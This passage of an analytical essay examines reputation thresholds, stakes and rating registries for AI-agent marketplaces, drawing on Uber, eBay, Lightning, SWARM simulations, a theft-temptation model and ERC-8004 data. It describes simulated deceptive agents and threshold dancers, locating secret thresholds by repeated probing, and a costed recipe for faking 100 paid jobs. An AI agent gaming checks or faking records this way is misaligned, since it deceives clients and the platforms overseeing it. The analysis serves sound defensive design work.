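Long windows are necessary because single ratings are noisy. In an analysis of trips by frequent riders and drivers, differences between riders accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in ratings and differences between drivers for less than 5 percent.

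Athey and colleagues used Uber's phone data to check whether warnings changed how people drove. After a first warning, drivers handled their phones less, and their ratings rose by about 0.1 stars. Some of that rise could be chance, since a warning usually follows an unusually bad spell. Changes in the driving data are harder to explain by chance, but they were smaller. A score based on braking, speed and phone use improved by about 0.03 standard deviations after a first warning and 0.12 after a third. Drivers may have improved in ways that a phone can't measure, such as by cleaning the car.

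Stanford's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025) reports that drivers kept driving better after Uber told them they were no longer at risk. It also reports that the drivers Uber removed were significantly worse than average on the phone data, so Uber was excluding roughly the right people. The 2019 draft of *Service Quality on Online Platforms* found that Uber's drivers drove better than licensed taxi drivers, but the version revised in 2025 found only that they were comparable.

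Warnings about an agent should go to its operator, who can look for the fault before the agent loses access. But a series of warnings before exclusion suits poor work better than theft. Riders rated about 30 percent of trips, so even a terrible driver would complete about 420 trips before permanent exclusion. An agent doing a thousand jobs an hour would complete that many in about 25 minutes. A platform would therefore have to block a suspected theft at once and use warnings only for poor work.

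### Choosing among the agents that pass

A threshold limits who may do a job, but clients still have to choose among those who qualify. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) simulated several ways of choosing. In its market, 1,000 agents, a tenth of them suppliers, traded for six months. A fifth of the agents were scammers who made many small purchases from each other to raise their ratings. The system gave more weight to ratings from larger purchases.

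An honest agent's average purchase was 100 times the size of a scammer's in the "healthy" version of the market, but only ten times in the "unhealthy" version. Scammers bought ten times as often, so in the unhealthy market each scammer's fake purchases added up to about as much as an honest buyer's real ones.

| How buyers choose | Lost to scams, healthy market | Lost to scams, unhealthy market | Average satisfaction, healthy market |
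|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation system | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.55 |
| Highest-ranked supplier | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.61 |
| In proportion to score | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.55 |
| At random above a threshold | 0.04% | 1.05% | 0.61 |

In the healthy market, choosing at random among suppliers above the threshold spread the work among them and left buyers as satisfied as always choosing the top-ranked supplier. In the unhealthy market, buyers using the same rule lost about 26 times as much as they did with no reputation system. This is probably because a scammer who passes the threshold is as likely to be hired as the best honest supplier, whereas buyers who always choose the top-ranked supplier are fooled only when a scammer ranks first.

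Kolonin and colleagues note that no agents joined or left their simulated market, so it couldn't show the main drawback of choosing the top-ranked supplier, which is that newcomers never get hired. They preferred choosing suppliers in proportion to score because this ranked honest suppliers most accurately in the healthy market. For high-value work, choosing randomly among suppliers above a threshold looks attractive only if the platform has some other protection against faked ratings.

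### Making an attacker pay for access

Computers on the Lightning Network pass along bitcoin payments for each other, and the network's developers have designed a reputation threshold that doesn't use client ratings. An attacker can "jam" a node by sending payments through it and leaving them unfinished, which ties up capacity that honest payments need. In the proposed defence, a node sets aside part of its capacity for traffic without a reputation, and an attacker who wants to tie up more than that has to build a reputation by paying fees.

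Kirk-Cohen reported simulations of the scheme in *Outgoing Reputation* (October 2025). Before jamming a node, an attacker had to pay nearly 300 times what the node normally earned to fill its payment slots, or nearly 3,900 times to tie up its money. The target came out far ahead in both cases. In a simulation on a snapshot of the real network, honest payments without a reputation, averaging $10 or $100, failed about as often with the defence as without it.

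The threshold works here because access costs more than the damage it allows, as an exposure cap requires. But if an attacker jams a chain of nodes, only the last one receives the compensating fees. The figures also come from attacks the designers thought of, and the designers still planned to check the scheme against real data.

Most work by agents is harder to protect in this way. A node can detect directly whether a payment finishes, and jamming costs it a limited amount of revenue. A client, however, may not find out for months that an agent copied its customer list, and the fees earned from that agent's earlier jobs may not cover the harm.

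### Freezing agents that cross a limit

A platform also has to decide when an agent that has passed a threshold should lose its access again. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with SWARM, a simulator that gives each interaction a probability of being beneficial instead of a verdict of good or bad. It first combines four signals, each between −1 and 1:

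*v* = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement

Progress measures how far the task got, and engagement measures how the other party's involvement changed. The rework signal is 2 × 0.3ⁿ − 1 after *n* rounds of rework, so it starts at 1 and drops to −0.4 after one round. The checks signal averages two similar penalties, one for rejections by a verifier (with 0.4 in place of 0.3) and one for misuse of tools (with 0.5). SWARM then converts *v* into a probability:

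*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵛ)

Suppose the data-analysis agent scores 0.8 for progress and 0.2 for engagement, with one round of rework, no rejections and one misuse of a tool. Then *v* is 0.38 and *p* is 0.68. In the simulator, "toxicity" is the average of 1 − *p* over accepted interactions, so this job contributes 0.32. Without the misuse, *p* would be 0.72, so opening a forbidden table lowers it by only 0.04, another example of the weakness of weighted sums. An interaction with no progress but perfect marks otherwise gets 0.77, slightly above the average of 0.74 that Aiersilan and Savitt report for honest agents. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the formula against human judgements.

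The simulated agents follow fixed scripts:

- **Honest** agents make good progress with little rework.
- **Opportunistic** agents do mediocre work to save effort.
- **Deceptive** agents achieve nothing but keep the other signals high.
- **Adversarial** agents try to do harm, and an adaptive kind behaves well for a while after a freeze and then starts again.
- **Cautious** agents deal only with partners who have clean histories, and some of them copy what their partner does.
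- **Threshold dancers** aim to stay just inside the limit at which the platform would freeze them.

Aiersilan and Savitt put the most stress on their finding that strict rules cut welfare by 40 percent, from 181 to 109, while toxicity stayed at 0.300. But the strict scenario also added a second opportunist and an adversary to the baseline's three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver, and it used larger gains and losses per interaction. The 40 percent drop therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the strict rules. Because toxicity stayed the same with a worse mix of agents, the rules might even have helped.

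A cleaner test keeps the agents and payoffs of the strict scenario and changes only the toxicity at which SWARM freezes an agent:

| Freeze limit | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

Compared with the loosest limits, a limit of 0.35 reduces toxicity by about 8 percent and welfare by about 26 percent. A limit of 0.20 is worse on both counts, probably because it also freezes honest agents, whose toxicity averages about 0.26. (The same table gives adversarial agents an average *p* of 0.098, below the formula's minimum of 0.119, so the table's figures may be unreliable.) The best limit in this simulation lies between the toxicity of honest agents and that of the others, and a real platform would have to find its own.

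These experiments don't test deterrence, because scripted agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a penalty, a limitation Aiersilan and Savitt list. Raising the share of interactions that SWARM audits from zero to half left toxicity at about 0.30. Making agents fully liable for the harm they caused turned total welfare negative and didn't change toxicity at all. The experiments can show the losses from removing agents, but not how many operators would behave better under the threat of removal.

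The decay test also doesn't show how slow recovery affects outcomes. After each round, SWARM multiplies every agent's reputation by a factor between 0.70 and 1. Toxicity was 0.292 and welfare 118 without decay, compared with 0.303 and 108 at a factor of 0.70. The decay shrinks all reputations, including those of agents that have done nothing wrong, and it would move a negative score back towards zero, which speeds up recovery. Reputation also counts directly towards each agent's payoff in SWARM, so shrinking it can lower welfare even if no agent changes its behaviour.

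Agents that hover just inside a limit are a concern, but SWARM's evidence on them is muddled. The scenario with threshold dancers had the highest welfare (355) and a toxicity of 0.353, and it failed the study's safety criteria in every run. Aiersilan and Savitt say the dancers operate just below a limit of about 0.35, yet the configuration sets the limit at 0.80. The scenario also had eight agents while the baseline had five, so the welfare figures are hard to compare. In a more persuasive companion simulation, an agent gradually cut the cost of its interactions by 98 percent and still passed every pass-or-fail test, while the continuous measures showed its quality falling.

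### Whether to publish the rule

An operator can most easily keep an agent just above a threshold when they know what the threshold is. If a platform announces a 90 percent threshold, an operator whose agent succeeds 97 percent of the time can switch to a cheaper model and let the success rate fall most of the way to 90 percent. Something similar happened on eBay after it redesigned its seller badge in 2016, dropping most consumer reports and adding measures of what sellers do, such as shipping fast. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that sellers improved on the measures in the new rule, and that a clearer threshold led sellers to do just enough to reach it.

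A known threshold also affects the people who give ratings. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* attributes the scarcity of lower ratings to riders knowing that drivers need a minimum score to keep working. Business Insider's *Uber's internal charts show how its driver-rating system actually works* had already made that minimum public, describing a 2014 company document that put it at 4.6.

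Hiding the rule also has drawbacks. A penalty can't deter an operator that doesn't know about it, and the operator can't tell which faults to repair. *Fired by an App* (2023), a report critical of Uber and Lyft, says that drivers can suddenly lose their livelihood under thresholds that the platforms don't always define clearly. Uber says in *Fairness in the driver seat* that drivers can now see reports about them in the app and respond before the company removes anyone.

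A secret threshold is also unlikely to stay secret in a market of agents. Suppose an operator knows that the threshold lies between 0.80 and 1.00. It can raise an agent's score to 0.90 and see whether the agent gets valuable work. Each such test halves the range, so five tests locate the threshold to within 0.01. An operator with several accounts could run all five in one afternoon, before an honest operator with one agent had found the threshold.

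It seems better to publish the threshold and the penalties but hide which jobs the platform will check. Operators then know what they have to achieve, but they can't save effort by working carefully only on the jobs that will be checked. eBay did something similar in 2009, when it announced a limit on complaints but counted them in records that only it could see. A rising exposure cap also helps, because it has no single threshold for operators to stay just above. If every drop in quality lowers the cap a little, an operator that lets its agent slip from 97 to 91 percent has its cap reduced immediately.

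### Protection and incumbents

Every threshold that depends on a record favours those who already have one. Probation limits a new agent to small jobs, which provide little evidence of how it would handle large ones, while established competitors keep adding to their records. After eBay's 2016 redesign, sales became more concentrated among large sellers.

Sellers who would gain most from a badge often have the most trouble getting one. Elfenbein, in *Market structure reputation and value quality certification*, found that eBay's top-rated badge in Britain raised demand most for sellers with short records and in categories where few others had it. Yet eBay's 2009 criteria required at least 100 transactions. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* reports a field experiment in which another large marketplace added a tier that was easier to reach and depended less on a seller's history. The added tier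 increased demand for good new sellers. This is direct evidence for using several tiers rather than a single threshold, at least for human sellers.

An exposure cap based on income has the same bias. An operator that earns 5,000 per period can safely hold a hundred times as much as one that earns 50, even if the smaller operator's agent is better. The difference reflects how much each has to lose, so removing it would also remove protection. A small operator can make up the gap with a stake if it can raise the money, or it can take on a large job in instalments without a stake. If the work can't be divided, such as access to a whole customer database, a small operator without a stake has to wait until its income grows.

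## Why a good reputation can make cheating more profitable

As an operator's income grows, clients also entrust more to its agent, so there is more to steal. The lockout example left this out, since it held the temptation at 1,000 whatever the agent's record. In *Tempting the Agent*, Federico Gatta, Manuel Naviglio and Francesco Tarantelli let the temptation grow with the record, and find that the temptation can grow faster than the reward for staying honest.

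### What an agent earns by honesty and by theft

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent has a score *F* and a record depth *M*, each between 0 and 1. These determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in one period. This value rises with both *F* and *M*, though each further increase adds less, and it is zero if either is zero. In their numerical work, they use *v* = √(*FM*). An agent with a score of 0.9 then receives business worth 0.3 if its record depth is 0.1, and 0.9 if its record depth is 0.9.

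After a period of honest work, a new rating replaces a share λ of the old score, so 1 − λ corresponds to the memory factor φ. Depth adjusts similarly, at a rate ρ.

Each period, the agent either works honestly or steals. Its payoffs for that period are:

honest work: *fv* − *asv* − *c*(*q*)

theft: (θ − *s*)*v* − *k*

An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business and pays *c*(*q*) to produce work of quality *q*. If the platform requires a stake, the agent must lock up a share *s* of the business, and it forgoes the *a* per period that each locked dollar could have earned elsewhere. A thief takes a share θ of the business, forfeits the stake and pays *k* to start again.

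Let *v* = 1 stand for $10,000 of clients' money a month. With the paper's baseline figures, the agent earns a 6 percent fee or can steal 70 percent of the money. At full business, that is $600 in fees or $7,000 from theft. Starting again under a new name costs $500, and the new name attracts only $100 of business a month.

Those payoffs cover a single month. To include the future, write *V* for the most an agent can earn from a given score and depth onwards, in today's money, and γ for the discount factor as before. The temptation to steal is the total value of stealing now minus the total value of working honestly now:

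Δ = (θ − *s* − *f*)*v* + *asv* − *k* + γ*V*(after theft) − max[γ*V*(after honest work) − *c*(*q*)]

The first term is what the thief takes, less the stake it loses and the fee it gives up. The second is the cost of locking up the stake, which a thief avoids. The third is the cost of starting again, and the fourth is the value of the thief's remaining future. The last is the value of the future for an agent that works honestly this period at the most profitable quality. The agent steals if Δ is positive.

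### When part of the record survives

A thief's future depends on how much reputation it keeps. Gatta and colleagues compare a thief that has to start under a new name with one that keeps its old name and gets a terrible rating. Everything else in Δ is the same in both cases, so the difference in temptation is

γ[*V*(old name) − *V*(new name)]

After a theft, an agent's old name is worth at least as much as a new one if its score is still at least as good and its record at least as deep. Theft is therefore at least as attractive when more of the record survives as when less does.

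The effect can be large. An agent with a score of 0.9 and a depth of 0.5 handles about $6,700 a month. If λ and ρ are both 0.1, a theft lowers its score under the old name to 0.81 but raises its depth slightly, to 0.52, because the theft counts as one more observation. The agent still attracts about $6,500 of business under that name, compared with $100 under a new one.

The proof holds the value function *V* fixed, but in a real market the rule for treating thieves would change the value of every reputation. When Gatta and colleagues solved the whole model numerically for each rule, forcing thieves to start again still generally left fewer combinations of score and depth at which theft was profitable.

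This is no argument for making new names easy to get, because an operator will choose whichever option costs it less.

### When temptation rises with reputation

An agent with a better record has more to lose by cheating, but it can also steal more. Gatta and colleagues show that temptation rises with reputation if the extra amount the agent could steal grows faster than the extra value of staying honest. Their general condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is hard to apply because it depends on bounds on *V*. It also assumes that demand never changes abruptly with the score, but √(*FM*) changes abruptly near zero.

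They get a much simpler condition by supposing that reputation hardly moves unless the agent steals. In the limit, where λ and ρ are zero, an honest agent handles the same business for ever and earns *fv*/(1 − γ) in total, if there is no stake. A thief takes θ*v* once, plus or minus amounts that don't depend on *v*. Temptation therefore rises with business if

θ > *f*/(1 − γ)

A good reputation makes cheating more profitable only if the share an agent can steal exceeds the fees it would earn on the same business over its whole future. An exposure cap prevents the share from exceeding those fees.

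With the baseline figures, everything depends on the operator's patience. At γ = 0.90, future fees are worth 60 percent of a month's business, less than the 70 percent that a thief can take. At γ = 0.95, they are worth 120 percent. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

| Business per month | Honest for ever, γ = 0.90 | Steal and restart, γ = 0.90 | Temptation, γ = 0.90 | Temptation, γ = 0.95 |
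|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $254 | −$346 | −$886 |
| $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,354 | −$46 | −$2,386 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 | +$554 | −$5,386 |

For the impatient operator, temptation rises with each row of the table, but the condition shows only whether temptation rises or falls, not whether theft pays. Theft still doesn't pay at $4,000. It starts to pay at about $4,460 a month, and nearly half of all combinations of score and depth put the agent above that point. For the patient operator, a better record makes theft steadily less attractive.

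The formula's main weakness is that it treats reputation as fixed. A thief's new name never earns more than $100 a month, which makes theft look less profitable than it is, and an honest agent keeps its score without effort, which makes honesty look more profitable. Gatta and colleagues checked the formula against full numerical solutions. With λ and ρ at 0.001, the boundary between honesty and theft was almost where the formula puts it. As they raised both to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, the boundary moved away from the formula's prediction, and in some places temptation no longer rose with reputation.

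With an update rate of 0.001, a score takes around a thousand periods to change much, while an operator with γ = 0.90 looks about ten periods ahead. These values may fit an old firm with an impatient new owner, but they don't fit an agent that can rebuild a record in an afternoon. For such an agent, only the full numerical solution is a reasonable guide.

The model also assumes that a theft always damages the agent's reputation in the next period. If clients take three months to notice, the agent can steal for three months before its reputation falls. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) lists exploiting this delay, called reputation lag, among the standard ways sellers cheat.

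### Ways to use up a good record

The best-known strategy is to do many small jobs honestly and then steal once on a large one. The preparation costs the operator nothing, because the honest jobs earn fees. Weighting ratings by value makes this slower, but *ReputationPro* (2013) treats value as just one of several ways in which the next transaction can differ from those behind the score. For example, an agent could build its record on proofreading and then use it to get work handling payments. The model leaves this out, because *v* depends on the score and depth regardless of which jobs produced them.

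Limiting the size of each transaction is only a partial remedy. Gaur and colleagues credit one such system, Trunits, with solving the value-imbalance problem, but say it still suffers from sudden exit. Without a cap on the total, an agent can take many permitted jobs at once and vanish. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes sudden exit as what a seller does when it no longer has any use for its good reputation, which in the model means its γ has dropped to zero.

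An agent can also alternate between honest work and theft. Suppose an agent with a deep record works perfectly for nine months and steals in the tenth, then repeats the cycle, on a platform that averages its ratings with a small λ. Its score stays near 0.9, and it makes about $11,800 every ten months from fees and theft, compared with $6,000 for an agent that is always honest. This strategy works only if clients rely on the average alone.

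Better scoring makes it much less profitable to alternate between good and bad behaviour. *ReDS* (2012), a reputation system for networks in which computers look up data through one another, includes an analysis of an attacker that does this. The attacker either stops attacking while it rebuilds its score or keeps a low score and gets few chances to attack. Under one fast-learning and heavily biased scoring rule, it could expect to make exactly one attack, whatever the threshold. A single failed lookup does little damage, but an agent with access to a client's bank account may need only one attack.

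Attackers can also combine strategies. According to *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, Kerr and Cohen found that combined attacks by sellers defeated every trust model they investigated.

An operator can also let quality slip without ever stealing. Gatta and colleagues prove that, if the agent always stays honest, the most profitable level of effort never rises as the score rises, because each extra point of score attracts less extra business. At full depth, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.3 attracts another $1,005 of business a month, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 attracts only $543. With the paper's cost figures, holding a score of 0.9 costs $820 a month in effort and brings in $569 in fees, a loss of about $250. Letting the score settle at 0.5 gives a profit of about $350.

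A longer record, by contrast, makes each point of score worth more, and the most profitable level of effort never falls as the record gets deeper. At a depth of 0.1, raising the score from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only $172 of business, so an agent with a high score and a short record has the least reason to keep trying.

### The Wall Street Market exit scam

A marketplace can also use its own good reputation to steal more. Wall Street Market was a dark-web site for drugs, stolen data and malware, with about 5,400 vendors and 1.15 million customers. It held buyers' payments in escrow until vendors delivered. By early 2019 it had gained a reputation as the world's leading dark-web market, which brought in many new vendors and customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Germans Who Allegedly Operated Dark Web Marketplace* (2019), its three administrators took about $11 million from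 escrow and user accounts in April 2019. Vendors discovered on April 16 that they couldn't collect their money.

According to the criminal complaint, the site charged a commission of roughly 2 to 5 percent on each sale. To earn $11 million in commissions, the administrators would have needed to process another $220 million to $550 million in sales. This is the gap between θ and *f* in the model, since the site could take nearly everything it held but earned only a few percent for handling it honestly.

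The U.S. Department of Justice also alleges that the same people had done this before. An earlier site, German Plaza Market, closed in an exit scam in May 2016, and Wall Street Market opened five months later, in October. Investigators traced bitcoin from the first site to the second, and one defendant admitted that the three had run both.

The site's success may not have prompted the theft. DW's *German police arrest 3 in darknet probe* reports that police had been investigating the suspects since March and had noticed the administrators winding down the site. If the administrators suspected the police were close, future commissions were worth little to them. The model predicts theft either way, because a rise in *v* or a fall in γ can make it profitable. This case doesn't show which mattered more.

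### What a stake changes

With a stake, temptation in the simplified model rises with business if

(θ − *s*)(1 − γ) + *as* > *f*

Raising *s* makes this harder to satisfy if *a* is less than 1 − γ, because keeping one dollar locked up for ever costs an honest agent *a*/(1 − γ) in today's money, while a thief loses the whole dollar. If *a* is greater than 1 − γ, the honest agent loses more than the thief.

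In that case, a larger stake can make stealing more tempting for agents with a lot of business. In the simplified model, it still doesn't lead any honest agent to steal, as long as honest work stays profitable. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the stake is so expensive that honest work loses money.

Taking *a* as 3 percent a month, the formula gives the smallest stake that makes theft unprofitable at every level of business:

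| Discount factor per month | Stake needed on $10,000 of business |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | None |
| 0.90 | About $790 |
| 0.80 | About $4,140 |
| 0 (the operator is leaving) | About $6,080 |

The last row shows the stake needed when reputation has no effect. At γ = 0.90, the prospect of future fees reduces that stake by almost nine-tenths, so reputation is useful even where it can't deter theft on its own. But a platform doesn't know an operator's γ, and the operators most likely to steal are those who secretly plan to leave. If a platform sets stakes for the typical operator, it will deter only operators who are at least as patient as the typical one.

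A larger stake also makes each extra dollar of business less profitable, even when nobody steals, so agents have less reason to work for a better score. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

Instead of cash, the stake could be a deposit of computing time, or the agent's payment held in escrow with an added penalty for violations. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests both but leaves the details to later work. In the model, holding back this month's fee doesn't increase a thief's loss, because a thief already goes without that fee. Holding back several months' fees would increase it, but honest operators would have to wait for their money.

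### What locked capital costs honest agents

*AgentCity* would require a stake of $376,259 for one high-risk task in its moderate scenario. Honest agents get the stake back, but they can't use the money in the meantime. With another setting, which *AgentCity* recommends for such tasks, the stake is about $324,000 and locking it up costs about $89 a day. That implies the money could earn about 10 percent a year elsewhere, so locking up the larger stake would cost about $103 a day. By comparison, running the language model costs between 10 cents and a dollar per task.

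The designers accept that only institutions, pools and operators with idle capital could sensibly take on such work, and that clients would have to pay more to cover the cost. Stakes look unlikely to cost honest agents more than thieves at these rates. Ten percent a year is less than 1 percent a month, far below the 10 percent a month at which this effect would begin for an operator with γ = 0.90. The effect could occur for a very patient operator, but such an operator has the least reason to steal.

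*AgentCity*'s other remedy is for small agents to pool their money in a shared stake, but this also divides the penalty. If ten agents contribute equally to the $376,259, one that defects loses about $37,600 of its own money and the others lose the rest. The members then have a strong reason to vet each other, and may need a reputation system to do so.

### Who decides that misconduct occurred

An honest agent may also forfeit its stake by mistake. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for training groups of agents together, has a detector that flags suspicious agents, and every flagged agent forfeits its stake *s*. If *p* is the probability of a flag and *b* is what an unflagged agent gains, the expected change in its balance each round is

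(1 − *p*)*b* − *ps*

With a stake of $376,259, an agent loses an average of $376 per task if the detector wrongly flags one honest task in a thousand. That is as much as it would lose in interest by locking up the money for more than three days. At one in a hundred, it loses about $3,760 per task. For short tasks, the detector's accuracy therefore matters far more to honest operators than the interest they lose on their deposits.

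*BE-CTDE* also shares part of each forfeited stake among the agents that the detector didn't flag. This compensates honest agents, but it also gives them a reason to get their rivals flagged if they can influence the detector. Destroying forfeited stakes would remove that reason. Paying them to the victim would too, unless the victim can invent the harm.

When a job needs judgement, someone has to decide each case. Under ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a client puts the payment in escrow and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets it or the client gets it back. Gatta and colleagues leave self-interested evaluators to future research, but the same reasoning applies to such evaluators. An evaluator who earns $50 a case and rules on a stake of $376,259 could gain much more from one bribe than from years of honest rulings.

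The administrators of Wall Street Market held the money and also ran the site that settled disputes about it. Krebs on Security (2019) cites a report that, after the site collapsed, the moderator who had mediated between vendors and customers tried to extort both. He allegedly demanded 0.05 bitcoin, about $280, from users who had put identifying details in unencrypted support requests, and threatened to give the details to the police.

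A platform for agents can at least separate the job of holding stakes from the job of ruling on cases. Blockchain software can hold the stakes so that no administrator can withdraw them, and several independent evaluators can rule on large cases, so that a briber has to pay more than one of them. Evaluators could also put up stakes, but then someone would have to judge the evaluators.

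## Public rating registries and faked ratings

A blockchain can hold ratings as well as stakes. It is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so the owner of a marketplace can't quietly delete a bad rating or insert a good one. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for keeping such records about AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The first registries opened there in January 2026. They now run on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy.

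### What ERC-8004 records

The standard describes three registries:

- **Identity.** Each agent gets a numbered token that points to a file saying what the agent does and how to reach it. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's ratings go with it.
- **Reputation.** A rating consists of a number and up to two tags that say what the number measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a longer file with details of the task and proof of payment.
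- **Validation.** Independent parties would record here whether an agent's work passed their checks. They might run the job again, or verify a cryptographic proof of which code the agent ran. Singh reports that the developers withdrew this registry for rework, so the official deployment has only the other two.

The ERC-8004 registry accepts ratings from any address except those of the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. Raters need no stake and can use a newly created wallet, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*. They can later revoke a rating, though it stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply, such as evidence of a refund.

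The first draft of *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, and a later revision on Ethereum's standards site kept that rule. A commenter in the proposal's discussion thread objected that authorisation inhibits feedback without stopping fakes. That is right about fake praise, since an operator will authorise its own fake clients. But authorisation did block complaints from strangers who had never hired the agent. The deployed version has dropped the requirement, so it accepts such complaints.

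The ERC-8004 registry doesn't turn ratings into a reputation score. De Rossi and colleagues left that to outside services so that those services could develop more sophisticated formulas. Singh adds that people discussing the proposal feared a single official score would encourage gaming and monopolies. A program can get a plain average from the registry, but only by listing the raters to include. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* predicts that most services will pick raters they trust, such as a monitoring company that regularly checks whether agents are reachable. ERC-8004 also leaves any access threshold to whoever uses the ratings.

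### Tying a rating to a paid job

x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025, lets software buy services over the web. The seller's server answers a request with a price, the buyer's agent pays in a digital token that tracks the dollar, and the server delivers. The buyer can then put the payment's identifier in the file attached to its rating. MARC's *ERC-8004 Agent Identity*, the documentation of a small project, goes further and accepts a rating only with a valid proof of payment.

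Such a receipt proves that one wallet paid another, but not that the work was good or that the wallets have different owners.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the escrow standard from the last section, adds evidence about how the job ended by recording the evaluator's ruling. The client names the evaluator and sets a deadline when it creates the job. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, and the evaluator rules on it. If the deadline passes without a ruling, the client can get the money back.

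An optional program attached to the job can automatically send the result to ERC-8004, so every finished job would leave a record even if the client never rated it. The same kind of program can stop a client from hiring a provider whose reputation is below a threshold.

However, the client may act as its own evaluator. It can then reject good work it has already seen, take its money back and leave the provider with a bad mark.

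OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a beta version of a marketplace for agents in June 2026. A marketplace between the registries and their users could apply rules that the registries lack, such as ignoring ratings not tied to a payment. The largest measurement of the registries ended a month before the launch, so it can't show whether commercial marketplaces improve on the registries.

### What the registries contain

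That measurement comes from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers every registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026. The percentages of rated agents given below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
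| Agents with a rating | 4.8% | 4.8% | 56% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with a rating from an unflagged reviewer | 4.1% | 1.1% | 7.4% |

About 6,000 of the 173,000 registered agents, or 3.5 percent, have a rating from a reviewer that the researchers did not flag. In a separate count of about 34,000 agents, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that 95 percent had no client feedback and only about 0.5 percent had feedback from more than one client.

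The ratings that do exist are hard to compare, and an average of them all is meaningless. Some raters use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same tag. On Base, 730 entries record an agent's revenue in dollars.

Few ratings seem to come from paying customers. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment x402 normally uses. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid from a different wallet, but probably not most of them.

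To find fakes, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it, and flagged reviewers whose wallets had the same first funder. A shared funder suggests faked reviews but doesn't prove them, because a company that sets up wallets for its customers would also be the first funder of many genuine reviewers. The registrations show that platforms do act for large numbers of users. For example, an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, passed 6,909 agent identities on to different addresses. The method also misses a forger who funds each wallet from a different source.

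The wallets in the largest flagged groups worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same tags. This strengthens the case that their ratings were faked, because it looks much more like the work of a script than of customers.

Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The drop could be an attack on rivals, but a script that gives every agent about 70 would also lower scores, because most ratings on that network fall between 70 and 80.

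Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether fake ratings had cost anyone money. The sums at stake may be small so far, since the median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments that the researchers could attribute to it.

### Praise, complaints and circular trading

The simplest way to fake ratings is to use Sybil identities, many identities secretly run by one party. An operator can't rate its own agent directly, so it sends a little money to a new wallet and rates the agent from there. The median cost of a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. For the median agent that Xiong and colleagues tested, one extra perfect rating was enough to raise its average to 90.

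False complaints can do even more damage, because the registry allows almost any number as a rating, positive or negative. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

Restricting ratings to 0–100 prevents this, but complaints still have more effect than praise when the threshold is high. If agents need an average of 90, a forger must add one fake 100 for every two honest ratings to raise an agent's average from 85 to 90, but only one fake zero for every eighteen honest ratings to lower a rival's average from 95 to 90.

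Using the median instead of the average makes an attack harder because the forger needs about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. But if the rival has 180 honest ratings, 180 fake ones on Base cost only 49 cents.

In circular trading, the forger backs fake ratings with payments. It uses one of its wallets to hire and pay its own agent, leaves a perfect rating, and has the agent send the money back indirectly. Several operators can also do this together, with A hiring B, B hiring C, and C hiring A, so that each has real receipts from another operator. A platform could look for circular payments, but honest agents that hire each other for different tasks also create them.

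### What 100 fake paid jobs cost

Suppose a forger wants a record of 100 jobs at $10 each, all paid through escrow, and controls the client, the provider and the evaluator. The platform charges 1 percent of the payment for each completed job, the rate in MARC's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce*.

The forger pays the $10 to itself and can reuse it for the next job, so it loses only the platform's 10 cents and the network's transaction fees. Each job needs several transactions to create it, fund it, submit the work, accept it and post the rating, and a few more to move the money back. The estimate below allows for ten transactions per job, each at the median fee for posting a rating.

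| | Base | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees (100 × $0.10) | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Transaction fees (1,000 transactions) | $2.70 | $55.00 |
| Total | $12.70 | $65.00 |

For about $13, the forger gets a record of 100 clean jobs with proof of payment. The cautious scoring rule from earlier gives that record a lower bound of 0.971, which is enough to pass most thresholds.

ERC-8183 makes the platform fee optional, so the forger can set up its own escrow contract that charges nothing, which cuts the total on Base to $2.70. Anyone who reads these records should count only jobs from escrow contracts they trust.

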